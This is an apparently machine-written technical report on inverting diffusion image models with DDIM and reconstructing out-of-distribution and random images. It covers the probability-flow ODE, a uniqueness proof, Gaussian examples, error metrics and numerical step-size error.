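# Near-perfect diffusion inversion reconstructions of out-of-distribution and random images

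## Diffusion models, deterministic sampling and inversion

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Some sampling procedures add no further randomness, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. These procedures can also be run approximately in reverse to turn an existing image into noise from which the model will generate that image again. Image editors rely on this because a user who has the noise for a photograph can regenerate the photograph with changes. This reconstruction often works even for images that the model would almost never generate on its own.

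In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a model trained only on 256×256-pixel images of dog faces and used it to invert and reconstruct images of human faces, churches, bedrooms, galaxies and simulated astrophysical radiation fields. The model reconstructed these unfamiliar images about as accurately as it did dog faces. Across 1,000 test images, the mean absolute difference between original and reconstruction was 0.073 for both dog and human faces, 0.074 for churches, 0.072 for bedrooms, 0.067 for galaxies and 0.077 for radiation fields.

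The table of results does not give the pixel scale. An error of 0.073 is about 19 of the 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, and about 9 if they run from −1 to 1. In the same table, four methods for inverting GANs, an older type of image generator, have errors between 0.062 and 0.092 on faces from the generator's own domain. The diffusion errors are therefore too large to call the reconstructions near-perfect, though they vary little with the kind of picture.

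But the same model generates dogs when it starts from fresh random noise. When Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the sampling, a human face that deterministic sampling had reconstructed drifted towards a dog. They take the deterministic result as evidence that the model has "sufficient representation abilities" for arbitrary images. Another possible explanation is that a reversible procedure recovers any input, much as a substitution cipher can encode and decode text in a language its inventor never learned.

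### Adding noise and predicting it

Write an image as an array $x_0$ of $D$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Training mixes it with an array $\epsilon$ of independent Gaussian noise, each entry with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The index $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ rises from 0 to its maximum $T$, often 1,000, a fixed schedule lowers $\bar\alpha_t$ from 1 to nearly 0, so that $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. (The bar over the alpha is a matter of convention. As *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) points out, the paper that introduced the sampler described below writes plain $\alpha_t$ for the same quantity.)

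The only trained part is the noise predictor, a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ that takes the noisy array and the noise level and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

over random training images, noise arrays and noise levels. Under a squared loss the best possible output is an average: of all the noise arrays that could have produced $x_t$, each weighted by how probable the training distribution makes it. The training data enter the model here and nowhere else. For an array that noised training images would practically never produce, the loss puts almost no constraint on the output, and the network extrapolates.

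### The DDIM update and the probability-flow ODE

The first widely used sampler, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), injects new random noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports a sampler that injects none. This is DDIM, the most common deterministic sampler. One step first estimates the clean image,

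$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),$$

and then puts the predicted noise back at the next lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Repeating this step from $t=T$ down to $t=0$ turns a starting noise array into a picture. The sampler can use only a subset of the noise levels, say 50 out of 1,000, in which case $t-1$ means the next level in the subset. A single parameter interpolates between the random and deterministic versions. Zhu and colleagues increased this parameter when the human face turned into a dog's.

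A change of variables makes the structure easier to see. Let $\bar x_t = x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ be the rescaled array and $\sigma_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ the ratio of noise to image. The two formulas above then collapse into one:

$$\bar x_{t-1} = \bar x_t + (\sigma_{t-1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation numerically: evaluate the slope at the current point, then walk in a straight line to the next. As the steps shrink, the sampler approaches the solution of

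$$\frac{d\bar x}{d\sigma}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, reached the same place from the other side. They described noising as a continuous random process and showed that every such process has a deterministic counterpart, which they named the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). For the noising formula above, with $\beta(t)$ the rate at which noise enters and $p_t$ the distribution of noised training images at level $t$, it reads

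$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,\bigl[x+\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\bigr].$$

The gradient term, called the score, points towards arrays that are more probable at that noise level. A noise predictor can be used to estimate the score, which equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for an ideally trained network. In the DDIM paper, Song and colleagues proved that, with an ideal noise predictor, their small-step equation is equivalent to a special case of the probability-flow ODE. The discrete samplers differ slightly because DDIM takes Euler steps in $\sigma$ and the probability-flow sampler takes them in $t$, but their updates agree when neighbouring noise levels are close. More recent theory, such as *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025), treats ODE-based samplers in general as time-discretisations of the probability-flow ODE.

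The ODE and the random process share the same distribution at every noise level. If a large collection of training-like images follows the exact ODE to level $T$, the resulting collection therefore has the statistics of Gaussian noise. This property does not determine where a particular image ends up, let alone one from outside the training distribution. But the ODE can start from any array, including an out-of-distribution image, and under mild conditions its solutions can be followed in both directions without loss.

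### DDIM inversion

Going from picture to noise means solving the DDIM update for $x_t$ when $x_{t-1}$ is known. Rearranged, the update becomes

$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The unknown $x_t$ now stands on both sides, because the noise predictor needs it as input. DDIM inversion gets round this with a substitution, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, set out clearly: it replaces $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ by $\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1)$, the noise predicted at the previous point. The procedure is then:

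1. Set the current array to the picture $x_0$.
2. Evaluate the noise predictor at the current array and noise level.
3. Use that value in the formula above to compute the array at the next higher level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until level $T$. The final array is the noise code of the picture.

Ordinary DDIM sampling from the noise code, with the same model and list of noise levels, completes the round trip. Implementations of inversion vary slightly. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) describes a version that substitutes only the array and keeps the new noise level, using $\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t)$.

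In the rescaled variables the cost of the substitution takes one line to work out. A step up adds $(\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1)$ to the array, and the step back down subtracts $(\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. What remains is

$$(\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr].$$

This expression does not contain the true noise. Neighbouring predictions cancel when they are equal, however badly they estimate the noise in the array, and leave a residue when they differ, even if both are good. These residues accumulate over a round trip of many steps, by amounts that depend on the step size and on how fast the predictions change. The round trip therefore tests whether the noise predictor is consistent along a path, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy.

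A close reconstruction also does not guarantee that inversion has found the right noise code. Zeng and colleagues tested this on images they had generated from saved noise arrays. They measured the errors in the recovered code and the regenerated image separately, and found that existing methods reconstructed images reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the original noise. Photographs and scans have no saved starting noise to compare with, so researchers can usually report only the reconstruction error.

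### Pixel space and latent space

In the dog-face model the array $x_0$ holds the pixels themselves, but in most large text-to-image systems it holds a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image into a smaller array and a decoder network $\mathcal{D}$ expands that array into an image again. They then trained the diffusion model on the compressed arrays, so training and sampling take much less computation. Stable Diffusion v1, the best-known latent diffusion model, compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a latent array of 64 by 64 positions with 4 channels (16,384 numbers).

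All the formulas above carry over, with the latent array $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$ in place of the image. The round trip gains two stages, encoding the picture before inversion and decoding the latent array after sampling from the noise code. *EasyInv* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes inversion and sampling for Stable Diffusion and traces the main error in the recovered latent array to the mismatch between the noise predicted during inversion and during sampling. The noise predictor in such a system also takes a text prompt, so changing the prompt between inversion and sampling changes the path.

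The autoencoder adds its own error, so even a flawless sampler returns $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))$ rather than $x$. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly with an adversarial loss, which rewards outputs that look locally like real images. They describe the effect as confining reconstructions to the "image manifold", meaning realistic-looking pictures. This suits photographs but could well harm reconstructions of X-rays or random pixels, so a poor result from a latent diffusion model may be due entirely to the autoencoder.

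The word "latent" has two uses in this literature. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, use it for the noisy arrays along the sampling path of a pixel-space model. In this report, "latent" refers only to the autoencoder's output, and "noise code" refers to the array at the noise end of the sampling path.

### Out-of-distribution images and the two roles of noise

An out-of-distribution image is one that a model's training distribution would almost never produce, so whether an image qualifies depends on the training set. A human face is out-of-distribution for the dog-face model but not for a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The boundary is less clear for a training set of billions of captioned web images, because few kinds of picture are completely absent. In that case, Zhu and colleagues refer to domains that remain sparse in the data, such as astrophysical images.

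Random noise can serve as a code or as an image. A noise code enters at level $T$, and the sampler turns it into a picture. A noise image, like a photograph of television static, enters at level 0, and inversion has to find a code for it. The same array of numbers could be used either way, but the noise predictor also receives the noise level, so its output will generally differ between the two cases. Static is out-of-distribution as an image for any model trained on ordinary pictures, even though it is the sampler's normal input when used as a code.

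Nearly all Gaussian codes have about the same length, a property that recurs throughout the subject. The squared norm of a code is the sum of $D$ squared entries, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. The norm itself is therefore close to $\sqrt D$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large $D$ is. For the 16,384 numbers of a Stable Diffusion v1 latent array, $\sqrt D$ is 128, and a norm of 120 would be about eleven standard deviations below the mean. For the 196,608 numbers of the dog-face model, the norm is about 443.

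The array of all zeros has the highest probability density of any code, but random sampling will almost never produce anything like it, because almost all the volume lies further out. This is also why the definition of out-of-distribution is based on what a distribution would produce rather than on density. A code with the right norm can still be highly atypical. For example, an array in which every entry equals 1 has norm exactly $\sqrt D$ but no randomness. A typical code also needs the other statistics of Gaussian noise, such as independence between neighbouring entries.

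### Measuring reconstruction error

The basic measure is the mean squared error between an image $a$ and its reconstruction $b$,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b)=\frac1D\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2 .$$

Its value depends on the pixel scale: the same two pictures give an MSE four times as large on a scale from −1 to 1 as on one from 0 to 1. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes the dependence by comparing the error with the full range of pixel values, and expresses the result in decibels. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1,

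$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\,\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE},$$

so higher is better and each extra 20 dB means a tenfold smaller root-mean-square error. In brightness levels:

| PSNR | MSE (pixels 0 to 1) | Root-mean-square error, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.0001 | about 2.6 |
| 30 dB | 0.001 | about 8 |
| 25 dB | 0.003 | about 14 |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | about 26 |
| 15 dB | 0.03 | about 45 |

An error of 2.6 levels is hard to see in most pictures. One of 45 levels is obvious.

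The meaning of these figures depends on the image's content. Suppose one pixel in a hundred of a galaxy image has brightness 0.5 and the rest are black. An entirely black reconstruction would lose the galaxy but still score 26 dB. For an image whose pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a flat grey reconstruction scores about 11 dB, and another, unrelated noise image scores about 8 dB.

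Two further measures try to come closer to visible similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both images and compares them within each window. With $\mu$ for the mean brightness in the window, $s^2$ for the variance, $s_{ab}$ for the covariance and two small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ to prevent division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2s_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+C_2)},$$

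averaged over all windows. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated detail score near 0.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and measures the distance between their internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and larger values mean a worse match. Because the network and the judgements are both based on photographs, LPIPS is less reliable for a medical scan or a field of noise than for a street scene.

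"Near-perfect" has no agreed threshold on any of these scales, so the term is always accompanied by a number below. In the original DDIM experiment, Song and colleagues inverted and reconstructed test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a model trained on CIFAR-10, so the images were in-distribution. With 10 steps in each direction, the MSE was 0.014, which is 18.5 dB or about 30 brightness levels. With 1,000 steps, it was 0.0001 after rounding, or roughly 40 dB.

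## Why an exact deterministic sampler returns every image

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network and the pictures stayed the same while the number of steps rose from 10 to 1,000, and the squared error fell to less than a hundredth. Most of the error at 10 steps therefore came from the size of the steps, and little of it from gaps in what the network had learned about the pictures. This suggests an explanation for accurate round trips that would cover unfamiliar images as well:

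1. The exact flow of the probability-flow ODE is one-to-one on the whole image space. Every image has a noise code, and no two images share one.
2. Numerical inversion and sampling approximate that flow in its two directions.
3. The quality of the approximation does not depend much on whether the image is familiar to the model.
4. So one should expect a good round trip whether or not the model has learned anything about the image.

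"Flow" here means the map that takes each array along its own solution of the ODE, either to the noise end or back to the clean end. A short mathematical proof shows that this map is one-to-one. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and the experiments in the following sections test them. If the argument holds, an accurate round-trip reconstruction of a galaxy is not evidence that the network has learned something about galaxies, though it may well have.

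### Why two images never share a noise code

In the rescaled variables, the ODE is

$$\frac{d\bar x}{d\sigma}=v(\bar x,\sigma),\qquad v(\bar x,\sigma)=\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\frac{\bar x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},\,t\right),$$

where $t$ is the noise level whose noise-to-image ratio is $\sigma$, and the division by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ undoes the rescaling before the array enters the network. The ratio runs from 0 at the picture to $\sigma_T$ at the noise code. The proof needs three conditions:

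- The velocity $v$ changes continuously with $\sigma$.
- It is Lipschitz in the image. That is, some number $L$ satisfies $\lVert v(a,\sigma)-v(b,\sigma)\rVert\le L\lVert a-b\rVert$ for all arrays $a$ and $b$ and all $\sigma$, so a small change in the array changes the predicted noise by at most $L$ times as much.
- No solution blows up, meaning that none runs off to infinity before $\sigma$ reaches the end of its range.

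If one $L$ works for the whole space, the last condition follows from the others, because $\lVert v\rVert$ then grows at most linearly with $\lVert \bar x\rVert$ and no path can grow faster than exponentially. Some smooth networks have a finite $L$ only within each bounded region. For these, a separate growth bound, $\lVert v(\bar x,\sigma)\rVert\le C(1+\lVert \bar x\rVert)$, prevents blow-up by keeping each path inside a bounded region, where the Lipschitz condition holds.

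To see that a solution exists, write the ODE as an integral equation,

$$\bar x(\sigma)=\bar x(0)+\int_0^{\sigma} v(\bar x(s),s)\,ds,$$

and solve it by repeated substitution. Start with the guess that $\bar x$ stays constant, put this into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. On an interval of length $1/(2L)$ or less, the Lipschitz condition makes the largest gap between successive guesses shrink by at least half each time. The guesses therefore converge, and their limit satisfies the equation. A new interval can start where the last one ended, and finitely many intervals cover the whole range.

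Now take any two solutions $a(\sigma)$ and $b(\sigma)$. The squared distance between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2\,(a-b)\cdot\bigl[v(a,\sigma)-v(b,\sigma)\bigr],$$

which the Lipschitz condition confines between $-2L\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ and $2L\lVert a-b\rVert^2$. The distance can therefore grow or shrink at most exponentially:

$$e^{-L\sigma_T}\lVert a(0)-b(0)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert a(\sigma_T)-b(\sigma_T)\rVert\;\le\;e^{L\sigma_T}\lVert a(0)-b(0)\rVert .$$

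The upper bound implies that two solutions starting from the same picture are identical, so each picture has only one code. The lower bound implies that different pictures have different codes. Every array is the code of some picture, because the existence argument also works with $\sigma$ decreasing from $\sigma_T$. Following a path up to $\sigma_T$ and back down therefore returns exactly the original picture.

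This existence and uniqueness result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, and papers on generative models use it in much this form. In one dimension, *Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) uses a global Lipschitz bound and linear growth to prove that every starting point has a unique path.

The proof doesn't depend on the training data. Training sets the weights, and the weights set $L$, but the proof holds for any finite $L$. When Song and colleagues introduced the probability-flow ODE, they accordingly wrote that it can encode "any datapoint". Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, points out that the conditions a learned score must meet for a well-defined flow concern "the architecture, not the loss function or the training algorithm". He notes that a Lipschitz bound is easy to guarantee with smooth activation functions and bounded weights.

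Cont also proves that conditions weaker than a Lipschitz bound can be enough for sampling. These conditions allow exceptional starting points as long as they have zero total volume, so they give no guarantee for one particular image. They also cover only one direction, and he shows that an encode-decode round trip needs a further bound for the way back. A Lipschitz bound on the whole space covers every starting point and both directions.

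A one-to-one flow can still be sensitive to numerical errors. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network with respect to its own input. The rescaling reduces the constant at ratio $\sigma$ to $K/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and integrating this along the path replaces the exponent $L\sigma_T$ with $K\operatorname{arsinh}\sigma_T$. If the final signal coefficient $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.005, then $\sigma_T$ is about 14.1, and the flow can stretch or squeeze a distance by a factor of at most $28^K$, which is 28 for $K=1$ and about 22,000 for $K=3$. Numerical errors can grow by the same factor, causing the unstable inverses described in the next section.

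### A pixel ten standard deviations from the mean

The smallest example has images of a single pixel, whose training values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose the score is exact. At noise level $t$ the noised training values are Gaussian with variance

$$V_t=0.25\,\bar\alpha_t+(1-\bar\alpha_t)=1-0.75\,\bar\alpha_t ,$$

which rises from 0.25 at the clean end to almost 1 at the noise end. The score of this Gaussian is $-x/V_t$, so the probability-flow ODE becomes

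$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\left(\frac{1}{V_t}-1\right)x .$$

The signal coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls at the rate $\beta(t)\,\bar\alpha_t$, and $V_t$ therefore rises at the rate $\beta(t)(1-V_t)$. Substituting this gives $\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{2V_t}\frac{dV_t}{dt}\,x$, with the solution

$$x_t=x_0\sqrt{\frac{V_t}{V_0}},\qquad\text{and at the noise end}\qquad x_T\approx\frac{x_0}{0.5}.$$

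A pixel at 5 lies ten standard deviations from the mean, further out than all but about one training value in $10^{23}$. Its path looks like this:

| Signal coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ | Standard deviation of noised training values | Value of the pixel | Distance from the mean in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 7.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 9.62 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 9.98 | 10 |

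The code is 10, apart from a small remainder that disappears as $\bar\alpha_T$ goes to 0. Sampling multiplies the code by the inverse factor and returns exactly 5. The flow never moves the pixel towards the training data. The pixel is ten standard deviations from the mean both as an image and as a code.

An ideal network for different training data recovers the pixel equally well. If the training values had a standard deviation of 1, so would their noised versions at every noise level. The two terms of the ODE would then cancel, and the pixel would stay at 5. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) derives the same result in any number of dimensions for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. With standard Gaussian data, the complete flow returns each array unchanged.

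The same pixel has the code 10 under one model and 5 under the other, and each model takes its own code back to 5. Swapping the codes breaks the round trip, since the first model turns a code of 5 into 2.5 and the second leaves a code of 10 at 10. Training determines which code an image gets. With enough data and capacity and accurate optimisation, the data distribution alone determines the code of each input, which Song and colleagues state as an advantage of their method over other invertible models. That property does not affect whether the code leads back to the image.

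Real images have many correlated pixels, but Gaussian data of any dimension reduce to the one-pixel case. Rotate the axes to the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the training data along the $k$-th. In the rescaled variables, an image's deviation $c_k$ from the training mean along that direction follows

$$c_k(\sigma)=c_k(0)\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}{\lambda_k}} .$$

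*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the solution for general noise schedules, including the one DDIM uses. *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion* (2026) gives an equivalent closed form. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024) notes that the ODE applies the same map to starting points from any distribution, so the formula also holds for out-of-distribution images.

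The amount of stretching differs greatly between directions. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some component, and an unfamiliar image deviates from the mean by 0.5, or 50 standard deviations. The corresponding entry of its code is then about 50, whereas in a typical code it would be between −3 and 3. Sampling still returns the deviation of 0.5.

### Where the ideal flow breaks down

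The formula for $c_k$ divides by zero when $\lambda_k=0$, which happens in any direction where the training data do not vary. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* describes how the ODE splits in two when all the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The part of the array within the subspace follows the flow of the data, and the part outside it scales with the noise coefficient. That coefficient reaches zero at the clean end, so codes that differ only in the outside part produce the same picture, and a picture outside the subspace has no code.

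This matters because out-of-distribution images are the ones likely to lie in directions that the training images never take. Cont shows that the difficulty can also arise when the training data vary in every direction. In his one-dimensional example, the training values are uniform between −1 and 1, and noising adds Gaussian noise of variance $\tau$ without shrinking the value. For a point $x$ above 1 and a small $\tau$, the exact score gives a velocity of about

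$$\frac{x-1}{2\tau},$$

which becomes infinite as $\tau$ goes to 0.

His proof that no path starts outside the interval uses quantiles. In one dimension the flow keeps every point at the same quantile of the noised training distribution, so a point with 97% of the distribution below it at one noise level has 97% below it at all others. This is also why the Gaussian pixel stayed ten standard deviations out. At $\tau=0$ the whole distribution lies below 2, but at any positive $\tau$ every finite point has some of the distribution above it. A path from 2 would therefore start with 100% of the distribution below it and then have less than 100% below it, which is impossible because the flow preserves quantiles.

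Starting at a small positive noise variance $\delta$ restores the path. Under the velocity formula, the distance from the edge of the interval then grows roughly as $\sqrt{\tau/\delta}$. A point that starts at 2 is near 11 at $\tau=1$ when $\delta=0.01$, and near 101 when $\delta=0.0001$. Both return exactly to 2, but the code depends almost entirely on the choice of $\delta$. *FIRM* (2026), which applies the Picard–Lindelöf theorem to a flow-matching model for image reconstruction, likewise claims a unique flow only on intervals that end before the clean image.

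The one-to-one property holds for the exact score from any positive noise level upwards, and down to zero noise for any network that meets the three conditions. A typical trained network has finite slopes, so it cannot reproduce the infinite velocity of the ideal one. In real models, an image far from the training data has a code partly because the network estimates the score imperfectly near zero noise.

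### What the theorem leaves to experiment

The theorem applies to exact solutions, but DDIM inversion takes a limited number of steps. Premise 2 relies on these being Euler steps, which approach the exact solution as they shrink, but this does not establish how large the error is with 50 steps. *There and Back Again* (2024), which also treats DDIM inversion as Euler's method, uses 50 or 100 steps and cites image-editing work that uses 50 to 200 as a compromise between reconstruction quality and running time. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli say in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* that DDIM inversion becomes accurate only with many more steps, such as 1,000.

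Familiarity could also affect the size of the error, contrary to premise 3, because the training loss barely constrains the network far from the training images. The velocity error that controls how far a learned path strays from the ideal one gives all arrays equal weight. Cont bounds this error by the training error multiplied by a factor that depends on the integral of $1/p_t$. In standard diffusion models, this factor is finite over any bounded region but can be exponentially large where training images are improbable.

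A round trip can succeed with inaccurate predictions as long as they are consistent. But in improbable regions, the training loss barely constrains either the accuracy of the network's predictions or how sharply they change with the input. In principle, a network's predictions could vary smoothly around dog faces and change abruptly around galaxies. Its exact flow would still be one-to-one, but its 50-step reconstructions of galaxies would be poor. Only measurements on actual networks can show whether this happens.

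### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest test of the conclusion is a network with no knowledge of any image. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x,t)=0$ for every input, so that the network always predicts zero noise. The second term in the inversion formula vanishes, and each step only shrinks the array:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;x_0 .$$

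With $\bar\alpha_T=0.005$, the code is the original picture at about 7% of its contrast. The sampling steps multiply by the inverse factors and restore the picture to within rounding error. This works for a dog photo, an X-ray or random static, and with any number of steps, because the predictions at neighbouring steps are always equal and so introduce no error.

The same network is useless as a generator because it amplifies a fresh Gaussian code about fourteenfold and outputs static. The codes it produces from images are also easy to recognise by their small norm. For a 256×256 colour image with pixels between −1 and 1, the norm is at most 31, whereas a typical Gaussian code of the same dimension has a norm of about 443.

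It might seem that a typical norm would at least rule out such empty models. It does not. Draw one Gaussian noise array $c$, fix it for good, and let the network output $c$ whatever its input. Inversion now gives

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;c ,$$

and sampling takes $c$ away again, which restores every picture exactly. The code consists almost entirely of Gaussian noise and has very nearly the typical norm. The trick becomes visible only when one compares the codes of different pictures. All of them contain the same $c$, so any two lie at most 63 apart in the 256×256 example, while two independent Gaussian codes would be about 627 apart.

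These two networks are artificial because their output ignores the image. A network with random weights responds to its input, so its predictions vary along the path and the round trip need not be exact. As a negative control, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran standard inversion through an untrained network and still recovered recognisable images that kept some of the coarse structure of the originals. These reconstructions were well short of near-perfect, so the control supports the argument only for coarse structure, and how much accuracy a trained network adds has to be measured.

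### Invertibility by construction and by bookkeeping

Other generative models return any image for reasons that have nothing to do with small steps. Normalizing flows are generators whose layers all have exact algebraic inverses, and Kingma and Dhariwal's Glow, from 2018, is a well-known example for images. Its central device is a layer that splits the array into two halves, $u$ and $w$, and changes only one of them:

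$$u'=u,\qquad w'=s(u)\odot w+m(u).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and a neural network computes $s$ and $m$ from $u$ alone. Feeding the unchanged half $u'$ into the same network gives the values needed to undo the layer, $w=(w'-m(u'))/s(u')$. The network never has to run backwards, so it can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that no entry of $s$ is zero. Between these layers, Glow mixes the channels with invertible matrices.

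Glow can therefore encode and decode any image with only rounding error, even before training, when its weights are random. Training changes which code each image gets and which images new Gaussian codes produce. Glow's reconstructions are equally accurate whatever it has learned, which makes it hard to treat accurate reconstruction as a sign of learned representation. Song and colleagues place the probability-flow ODE in the same family of invertible models.

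Edit-friendly DDPM inversion poses the same problem with a random sampler. When Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the sampling, their human face drifted towards a dog, which could suggest that only deterministic sampling preserves unfamiliar images. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues reconstruct any image with a random sampler by keeping a record of the noise. One DDPM step computes a mean $\mu_t(x_t)$ from the network's prediction and adds fresh noise $n_t$ with strength $\rho_t$:

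$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t(x_t)+\rho_t\,n_t .$$

To invert the process, they choose a whole sequence of arrays $x_1,\dots,x_T$ in advance and solve each step for the noise that would lead from one array to the next:

$$n_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_t(x_t)}{\rho_t}.$$

Putting the stored noise back into the sampler gives

$$\mu_t(x_t)+\rho_t\,\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_t(x_t)}{\rho_t}=x_{t-1},$$

and $\mu_t$ cancels. If the network's mean is wrong by some error $e$, the stored noise contains $-e/\rho_t$ and corrects it. Any sequence of arrays will do, as long as it begins with the image. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues report reconstruction to machine precision, after a small adjustment in the algorithm that stops rounding errors from accumulating.

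The cancellation works only when $\rho_t$ is above zero. Common DDPM schedules add no noise at the last step, where the output depends on the network's prediction from an almost clean array. A fully deterministic sampler such as DDIM adds no noise at any step, so it has no noise term to hold the corrections, and the method does not apply to it.

This requires a much larger code. A sampler with 100 steps needs the starting array and 100 noise maps, each as large as the image, and infinitely many such collections reproduce the same picture. If $\mu_t$ were set to zero, the maps would just be the chosen arrays, rescaled. A single DDIM noise code has no such extra capacity, since it holds exactly as many numbers as the image. A good DDIM round trip is therefore more notable, although the zero-noise network achieves it too.

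The network's training does matter when someone edits the image, for example by keeping the stored noise and changing the text prompt. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues warn that edits may turn out badly if the chosen arrays are unlike those the network saw in training. They construct their arrays with the noising formula used in training, drawing independent noise for every level. This puts neighbouring arrays further apart than in ordinary sampling, so the stored noise has to be larger to connect them. On ten images from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the stored noise had higher variance than ordinary sampling noise and was negatively correlated from one step to the next.

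An earlier method, CycleDiffusion, also reconstructs images perfectly, but it chooses the arrays so that the stored noise closely resembles ordinary sampling noise. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues compared it with the edit-friendly method by shifting all the noise maps of a 256×256 image sideways by 1 to 16 pixels and sampling again. Both sets of maps returned the same picture before the shift. Afterwards, the CycleDiffusion maps lost the picture's structure, while the edit-friendly maps preserved it with minor damage.

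## Where numerical inversion loses accuracy

DDIM inversion keeps only the final noise code, with no stored noise maps to correct for the network's errors. Any mismatch between a step up in noise and the matching step down therefore affects the reconstruction. Premise 2, that numerical inversion and sampling closely follow the exact flow, depends on these mismatches being small. Smaller steps remove part of the error, but they have much less effect, or none, on the parts that come from the network's behaviour near zero noise, from text guidance and from the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model.

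### Step size

Write $h=\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1}$ for the size of one step in the noise-to-image ratio. The residue from one step up and back down is then approximately

$$-h^2\,\frac{d\epsilon_\theta}{d\sigma},$$

because two neighbouring predictions on a smooth path differ by about $h$ times the rate at which the prediction changes. The error of a single step is therefore of second order, and halving the step quarters it. Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, state the same order for one DDIM round-trip step. The whole path needs $\sigma_T/h$ steps, and that many residues of size $h^2$ add up to an error proportional to $h$, provided the flow does not magnify them much on the way. Doubling the number of steps should then halve the error and quarter the MSE.

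The noise prediction is the slope of the path, so its rate of change is the path's curvature. If the path is straight, the residue is zero at any step size, which is why the constant networks in the previous section reconstructed every input.
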